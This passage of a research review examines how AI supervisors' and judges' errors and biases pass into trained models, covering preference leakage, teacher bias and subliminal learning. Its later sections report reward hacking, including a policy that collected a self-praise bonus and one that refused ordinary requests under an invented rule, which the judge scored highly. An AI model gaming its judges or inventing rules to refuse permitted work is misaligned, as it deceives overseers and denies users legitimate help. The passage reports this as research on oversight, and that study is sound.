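The accuracies from Sang and colleagues at least limit the share of the supervisor's errors that the student could repeat. A supervisor assisted with background knowledge would mislabel about 251 of 1,000 new items, and the trained student would get about 152 wrong. Even if all the student's errors were also the supervisor's, the student would repeat only 61% of the supervisor's errors. Without assistance, the supervisor would make about 324 errors and the student about 174, so the limit would be 54%.

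The real shares could be much lower, and some of the supervisor's errors are unrelated to the assistant. So the figures rule out complete copying of the supervisor, but they can't show whether assistance made copying more or less common. Even this upper limit is missing for Lang, Huang and Li's students, because it depends on the assisted supervisors' accuracy.

In both experiments, the assistant and the student also came from the same base model, so even a count of shared errors would include some that the student had before training.

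To find the errors a student learned from assisted labels, researchers could write new questions of the kinds on which the assistant had misled the supervisor, then compare the answers of students trained on assisted and unassisted labels. If the student trained on assisted labels got more of them wrong, it would have learned the error from the assistant. Models of this size are cheap to train, so the comparison is missing more because of how the experiment was designed than because of its cost.

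The test would be more informative with a different model as the assistant, because any of the assistant's mistakes that appeared in the student after training would be easier to trace.

### A critic that misleads the judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a student with a deliberately bad assistant, but used rewards instead of stored labels. Their judge did not learn during the experiment, unlike the supervisors that Lang, Huang and Li trained.

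In one set of runs on mathematics problems, the researchers weakened the judge and told both players to mislead it. Alice, who wrote the solutions, had to give wrong answers. Bob, the critic, had to attack her solution if it was right and defend it if it was wrong.

Alice soon ignored her instructions, because correct answers still earned more. Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge often believed him. Its verdicts were less accurate than in ordinary debates with the same weak judge, but Alice's accuracy peaked at about the same level.

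In this case, the errors that the assistant added to the supervisor's verdicts did the student little harm. Kenton and colleagues don't establish why, but the way reinforcement learning uses rewards may explain it. The model writes several solutions to a problem and learns to favour those that score better than the others.

Suppose the judge approves 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones without Bob's inventions, and 60% and 20% with them. The judge then rejects many more right solutions, but a right solution still earns 0.4 more on average than a wrong one, so Alice has the same reason as before to solve the problem correctly.

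Stored labels offer less protection, and even reinforcement learning has none if the false objections work better against right solutions than wrong ones.

Preliminary runs also suggest that the critic needs to learn alongside the student. When Kenton and colleagues kept the critic fixed, the results were no better than with no critic, and sometimes worse. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's simulation, in which an ordinary critic helped as much as one selected for its most damaging critiques.

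However, the simulation chose among solutions to one question at a time. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that it could not capture a proposer that discovers a trick on one question and reuses it on hundreds of others. Real training rewards such tricks, so a critic that never changes may stop being useful once the student learns to get past it.

### Training a student on critiques of its own answers

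A critique can also go straight to the student, without a supervisor's verdict. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a weak model criticise a stronger model's answers and then trained the stronger model to answer as if it had already read the criticism. The critic doesn't have to produce the right answer. It might only point out that the reasoning skips a condition, leaving the stronger model to work out what follows.

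Before any training, the researchers tested how much critique quality matters. The stronger model, Phi-4, wrote an answer, read a critique from a much smaller Phi-4 model and revised its answer. The researchers used the true answers to find critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, or a right answer into a wrong one, and reused them on other attempts at the same question.

The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was right. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions precisely.

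| Critique used for the revision | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No critique and no revision | 74.8% | 72.3% |
| One that had spoiled a right answer | 68.2% | 81.6% |
| One chosen at random from the four attempts | 72.2% | 83.0% |
| The critique written for that attempt | 77.3% | 84.6% |
| One that had corrected a wrong answer | 80.3% | 86.0% |

On the science questions, a misleading critique was worse than none. On IFEval, even misleading critiques came with a large improvement, probably because the model benefits from rechecking its own answer. The experiment has no condition in which the model revises without a critique, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the critiques.

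In the training runs, the current student writes eight answers to each question, the weak model criticises each answer, and the student then revises its answers. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check rates the critique as relevant and useful.

They then compare two versions of the same model. The teacher is a frozen copy that reads the critique, and the student does not read it. Both assign probabilities to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at every point in the original answer, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's:

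loss = average over kept critiques of Σₜ KL( student(next token | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ teacher(next token | x, f, y₍<ₜ₎) )

Here x is the question, y₍<ₜ₎ is the answer up to token t, and f is the critique. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. After each round of training, the student writes new answers and the critic comments on them, so the critiques address the student's current mistakes.

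On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a best of 68.7% and was still at that level at the end. The science result is weaker. A smaller student trained on 129 GPQA questions improved from 38.2% to a best of 42.7% on 121 other questions, but finished at 39.3%. Its average over the ten rounds was about 40.5%.

The best figures come from choosing the best moment on the same questions that the researchers report, which exaggerates the benefit.

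The filter also uses true answers, so the supervision isn't as weak as the idea suggests. A student might improve almost as much by training on its own correct answers without a critic, but Jin, Li and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also didn't train a student on unfiltered critiques. Their results therefore show that filtered critiques can help a student, but not whether a student inherits a critic's errors.

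Some errors could pass even this filter. Suppose a critique of the file function recommends comparing paths directory by directory, and the test files include "/safedir_private/keys.txt" but no symbolic links. The revised program will pass the tests, so the critique will look useful and the student will learn an incomplete fix.

### What planted errors do to training

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Harvard trained students on bad critiques. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model drafted detailed descriptions of short videos. Trained experts with experience in areas such as filmmaking critiqued the drafts, the model revised them, and other experts reviewed the results. The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write, judge and criticise such descriptions.

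To find out which qualities of a critique matter, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the experts' critiques in three ways:

- It made critiques inaccurate by replacing a true point with a false one, such as saying that a man in black is wearing blue. If the draft was already correct, it added a false complaint.
- It made critiques incomplete by deleting a necessary correction.
- It made critiques unhelpful by removing the solution, so that "black, not white" became only "not white".

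They trained a separate student on each version, and other students on critiques that Gemini itself wrote. The description and critique scores measure how much the student's wording overlaps with a reference text. The middle column shows how often the student rated the corrected description above the draft, where guessing gives 50%.

| Training material | Description score | Prefers the corrected description | Critique score |
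|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.7 | 38.4% | 1.3 |
| Descriptions only | 12.0 | 50.9% | 5.5 |
| Gemini's critiques, written without seeing the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |
| Gemini's critiques, written after seeing the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
| Experts' critiques, made inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Experts' critiques, made incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Experts' critiques, made unhelpful | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
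| Experts' critiques before the final review | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Experts' critiques after the final review | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |

False statements did the most damage of the three planted problems. A student trained on inaccurate critiques wrote descriptions that scored about the same as those of a student that saw no critiques, and was slightly worse at recognising the better description. Omissions harmed the descriptions nearly as much. Leaving out the solution did less harm but still lowered the score by more than a quarter.

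The critique scores exaggerate the differences somewhat. The reference critiques include solutions, so a student trained on critiques without solutions will write critiques that overlap with them less, however well it understands the video. Gemini's own critiques may also score badly partly because Gemini writes differently from the experts.

Cen and colleagues scored overall performance, which doesn't show whether students repeated the planted mistakes. Many of those mistakes would be hard to repeat because the student can't predict them. For example, a critique might change black to blue in one video and left to right in another.

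False complaints about correct drafts are different, because a student that keeps seeing them can learn the simple habit of always finding fault and apply it to every new video. This would be a simulatable error, and it might explain why the student trained on inaccurate critiques did so poorly at choosing between descriptions. Counting how often each student criticises descriptions that contain no errors could test this.

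The test's reference descriptions came from the same process as the training data, in which an AI wrote a draft, an expert critiqued it and an AI revised it. If the drafting model regularly misses slight camera movements and the experts tend to miss them too, the omission will appear in both the training data and the references. A student that inherited the error would then get a higher score for it, as with the suggested labels that Schroeder and colleagues studied.

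## Students trained on an AI judge's labels and written feedback

When a supervisor always follows the assistant, the student in effect learns from the assistant. Experiments that train a student directly on an AI judge's output therefore show what the student would inherit if the supervisor never overruled the assistant.

### A small judge taught by GPT-4

Developers often have a large model such as GPT-4 compare other models' answers. Because large commercial models are expensive and hard to inspect, some developers use GPT-4's comparisons to train a smaller open model as a judge. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained two versions of such a judge from Mistral-7B. Each training item had a request, two answers, a written comparison of the answers and a label for the better one. GPT-4 supplied the comparisons and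 labels for one version, and the older GPT-3.5 supplied them for the other.

On two benchmarks of human preferences, the judge trained on GPT-4's output was more accurate than the one trained on GPT-3.5's. The differences were 0.5 and 1.8 percentage points with one training set, and 5.3 and 4.7 points with another.

The researchers then tested both judges on pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer. The pairs came from OffsetBias, which prompted GPT-4 to go off topic, make factual errors or leave something out, and took the better answers from other models. With the first training set, the judge taught by GPT-3.5 chose the better answer 26.9% of the time and the judge taught by GPT-4 18.2%. Liu and colleagues call this teacher preference bias, because the student favours answers by the model that taught it.

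In one test item, a user asks for two topics for a persuasive essay. One answer gives two topics. The other, by GPT-4, offers two themes for a classroom debate, each with arguments for and against. The student preferred GPT-4's answer and praised its vividness and depth of knowledge. GPT-4 rewarded similar qualities in the comparisons it wrote for the training data. In one, it praised an answer for a citation that "adds credibility", although the answer only mentions climate change and gives no source.

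The test may overstate the student's bias toward GPT-4's writing in particular. GPT-4 wrote every inferior answer, so a judge that prefers any polished but wrong answer would also score badly. Before training, Mistral-7B scored only 32.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and training on GPT-3.5's judgments lowered its score too. Liu and colleagues also don't report GPT-4's own score on the test, so they show a difference between two students but don't measure the same error in the supervisor.

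### Identical labels, different feedback

The student could have picked up this bias from GPT-4's labels or from its written comparisons. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept only the training items on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same answer. The two students then learned from the same labels, and only the feedback differed.

| Training items | Student of GPT-3.5 | Student of GPT-4 | Gap in points | Gap relative to GPT-3.5's student |
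|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ-pairwise, all | 26.9% | 18.2% | 8.7 | 32.3% |
| AutoJ-pairwise, same labels only | 23.0% | 18.0% | 5.0 | 21.7% |
| Preference Collection, all | 31.4% | 25.3% | 6.1 | 19.4% |
| Preference Collection, same labels only | 32.0% | 24.7% | 7.3 | 22.8% |

Much of the gap remained, so written feedback can pass on a bias that the labels don't show. Comparing the two sets of labels would have shown no difference between these supervisors.

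Liu and colleagues found a smaller gap when only the feedback differed, and conclude that labels also contribute to the bias. Their figures support this for AutoJ-pairwise but not for Preference Collection, where the gap grew. Even on AutoJ-pairwise, the gap shrank because GPT-3.5's student got worse, while GPT-4's student scored almost the same. Removing the disputed items also left fewer and probably easier ones, which could itself have changed the scores. The evidence that feedback passes on the bias is therefore stronger than the evidence that labels do.

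Written feedback matters in this way only if the student sees it, and a classifier or reward model usually doesn't. But some developers train models on written critiques, including the teams that worked on video descriptions and on critiques of a student's own answers. Their students could learn what an assistant tends to praise, even where all its verdicts are right.

### Cleaning the data with a second model

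Liu and colleagues' remedy is to have a second, cheaper model check GPT-4's work:

1. The second model labels the same pairs. The researchers use a sample of the pairs on which it agrees with GPT-4 to train a scoring model, and keep only training items where that model sees a large enough difference between the two answers.
2. The second model lists the serious flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's feedback to take them into account.
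3. The student trains on the remaining labels and the rewritten feedback.

With GPT-3.5 as the second model, the student's score on OffsetBias rose from 18.2% to 39.1%. Filtering the labels alone raised it to 27.4% and rewriting the feedback alone to 33.5%, which again suggests that the feedback was the larger source of bias. Accuracy rose on five of the six standard benchmarks and fell on the sixth, RewardBench, from 96.2% to 94.7%.

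The improved student still did worse than guessing on OffsetBias. The result also depends heavily on how strict the filter is. When Liu and colleagues tried three thresholds, the student scored 27.7% with the loosest, 39.1% with the middle one and 23.9% with the strictest, which left too few items. They appear to have compared the thresholds on the same tests they report, so the 39.1% may be somewhat inflated.

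Another option is to change the supervisor. When the second model was a small Qwen model, the full remedy brought the student to 37.3% on OffsetBias, but a student taught by Qwen alone scored 36.0%. Compared with that student, the remedy mostly improved accuracy on other benchmarks. Mixing the two supervisors' data without filtering or rewriting led to a lower OffsetBias score of 33.5%.

A second model could add its own bias. Liu and colleagues found no sign that students trained on labels filtered by GPT-3.5 had come to favour GPT-3.5's answers. They did not test for other biases, and the method can't remove an error that both models make, because their agreement determines which labels are used for training.

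### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a student trained on the judge's own writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 requests, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these students against each other.

Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini judge a contest between their two students. For each student, the researchers compare the win rate that its own model awards it with the average from both judges:

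excess = (win rate from own judge − average win rate) / average win rate

The preference leakage score is the mean, over the two students, of the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own judge exceeds its average win rate under both judges. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, each student's average win rate is 50%, and the score is 20%.

With Mistral-7B students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A larger Qwen student showed a similar pattern. The score measures only how far two judges differ, so the result near zero doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama judge fairly. If they share the same preferences and both overrate both students, the score won't detect this.

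Li and colleagues consider a judge related to the model that wrote the training answers if the two are the same model, if one learned from the other, or if they belong to the same family. The table gives the score for each case, using students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between the judge and the author of the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The author had learned from the judge's answers, same requests | 19.3% |
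| The author had learned from the judge's answers, different requests | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5) | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the judge's style passed through two rounds of training. A Mistral model learned from the judge's answers and then wrote its own, and a fresh Mistral model learned from those. Nearly all of the effect remained after the second round.

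These students had imitated the large models' text. When Li and colleagues instead gave students only the large models' choices between pairs of answers, the score fell to 5.2%. A label only marks which of two existing answers the large model preferred, so it gives the student less of a style to copy than a full answer does. The comparison isn't perfect, because the students that learned from labels had first trained on answers written by people. But like the experiment on GPT-4's feedback, it suggests that students pick up more of a model's habits from its text than from its choices.

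Style and layout explain part of the favouritism. When another model rewrote the students' answers in a different style but kept the content, the favouritism score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges don't seem able to identify what they are responding to. When asked to recognise their own students' answers, they did about as well as chance, although a simple classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time.

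Li and colleagues also looked for a practical correction, using pairs of answers with human verdicts. GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its own output more often than it wrongly favoured their rivals, by 17.8 points. Paraphrasing the answers did not reduce this gap in this test, but adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3 points.

If the assistant used to create a student's training data also evaluates the student, preference leakage can hide the errors the student inherited. Similarly, GPT-4 scored well when it was compared against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

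### How a small shift in labels becomes a reward difference

Labels pass on less than text, but a small bias in labels can still matter, because a reward model may learn it and reinforcement learning may then enlarge it. The usual way to connect preferences with rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

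Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Turned around, the formula gives the reward difference that fits a known preference rate p:

r₁ − r₂ = log(p / (1 − p))

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use this to work out what would happen if stressful working conditions changed what human raters prefer. Their paper presents a hypothesis with illustrative numbers and no measurements, but the arithmetic also applies to an assistant that pushes raters in one direction.

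Suppose two answers are equally good, one plain and one full of headings and lists. An AI assistant biased toward lists influences 20% of the comparisons, and in those it raises the chance that the rater picks the formatted answer by 15 percentage points. Raters then pick the formatted answer 53% of the time instead of 50%. A reward model that fits this rate exactly gives the formatted answer a reward advantage of log(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12.

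Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. If the strength of this penalty is λ, the best policy under the new rewards multiplies the odds of writing the list by:

e^(0.12 / λ)

With a λ of 1, the odds that the student writes the list rise by only 13%. With a λ of 0.1, they more than triple, so a student that used to write the two answers equally often would write the list about 77% of the time. A three-point shift in the labels would then produce a 27-point shift in the student's answers.

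Random mistakes, by contrast, pull every preference rate towards 50%, which makes the reward differences smaller but gives neither of two equally good answers an advantage. Hiring more raters would not remove the shift, which can also be hard to measure precisely when raters work under the same conditions. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. Raters who all use the same assistant could be correlated in much the same way.

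The calculation assumes that the reward model fits one pair of answers perfectly and that the policy is ideal. A real reward model has to fit many pairs at once, so it might miss a small shift or exaggerate it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on the same preference data, in which people's choices favoured features such as lists and jargon. It concludes that reward models often rely on such features more than they should.

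### Biases that reached the trained policy

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a policy trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than those of a policy trained on a simple rule that always preferred the larger model's answer. The paper suggests that GPT-4o's known bias toward long answers is the likely cause, but does not isolate its effect.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the cause clear by adding a bias themselves. One AI judge scored each answer normally, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. They trained a small Qwen model with each bonus on instruction-following tasks and health questions.

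In six of the eight cases, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its normal score stalled or fell. The worst result came from self-praise on health questions. That policy scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, below the 42.8 it scored before any training and the 47.4 achieved by the same training without the bonus.

The policy did not pick up the other two biases, which were blessings in the instruction tasks and the special layout in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in the model's answers for it to discover the reward. In the other six cases, the policy began exploiting the bias after 68 to 478 training steps and tended to do so sooner when the feature already occurred in good answers, which fits this explanation. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) similarly found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the flaw a policy exploits first depends on both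 how often the policy already produces the relevant pattern and how often the judge accepts it.

A bias can also pass from one AI judge to another and then to a policy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, to teach small judges, then used those judges to train policies. Some of the small judges learned only the large model's scores. Policies trained with these judges eventually earned nearly perfect scores from them, while the large model gave the same policies lower and lower scores.

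Other small judges also learned the large model's written reasoning. The large model gave high scores to the policies trained with these judges too, but for a bad reason. The highest-scoring policy refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them and declared the refusal correct. The large model still gave these outputs high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. On a public benchmark of creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of a much stronger model about 90% of the time.

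The small judges that had learned the large model's reasoning apparently shared its blind spot, which the policy exploited. This is another example of written text passing on something that the scores did not. The judges' overall agreement with the large model would not have revealed the shared blind spot. A 4-billion-parameter judge scored 85.9 for agreement if it had learned the large model's reasoning and 85.1 if it had practised reasoning without seeing that model's reasoning, yet only the first produced policies that the large model rated highly.

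### When a bias fails to transfer

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether labels can pass on a preference unrelated to the answers being judged. A Qwen model wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of it, instructed to love a particular animal, served as judge. For each request, the researchers selected the list that these instructions made relatively most likely and the one they made relatively least likely. A student trained on these choices became more likely to name that animal as its favourite, although it had seen only numbers. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas.

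Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, studied when students pick up a judge's preferences. They trained pairs of students that were identical except that one had a judge that preferred, say, elephants and the other a judge that preferred tigers. The students wrote invented syllables or numbers and received only the judge's scores. In 17 of 46 valid experiments, the students' preferences moved apart in the expected direction. The changes were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by a few per cent, and the students' actual answers often stayed the same.

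Kim and Choi explain the failures by breaking the process into stages, and it can stop at any of them. The judge's preference has to affect its scores. Learning to write the texts the judge scores highly then has to move the student towards the preferred animal. This effect has to build up during training and become large enough to change an answer.

When the judge and student came from different model families, the judge's preference still affected its scores, but the judge favoured different texts, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer. This is another reason to choose an assistant from a different family, although it applies to preferences unrelated to the task. A student from any family can still learn from wrong labels to accept path checks like the faulty one, because the pattern is in the programs.

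Using a judge from a different model family than the student does not guarantee that the student will avoid inheriting a trait, even when the preferences are unrelated to that trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that preference pairs can pass a trait such as flattery to several different student models if someone selects the pairs for that purpose. *Judging the Judges* (2026) points out that combining several judges does not remove the biases they share.

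The effect of a judge's errors also depends on whether the student can learn to trigger them. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of reinforcement learning with imperfect checkers. Random errors mostly slowed learning. Errors tied to particular questions, which the policy could not trigger, gradually reduced its accuracy or had a limited effect. The most damaging errors were wrong approvals that the policy could learn to trigger.

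*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) added faults to an accurate checker of arithmetic answers. When the checker approved any answer containing the word "python", the accuracy of the policy trained on it fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi. But when a fault worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, because solving the problem earned more reward.

The same might happen with a supervisor who catches half of an assistant's wrong approvals. Training would give a student little incentive to learn the error on problems it can usually solve. On problems it can rarely solve, though, a wrong answer that passes half the time would still get more reward than an honest attempt. Supervisors are also most likely to need an assistant on those problems.
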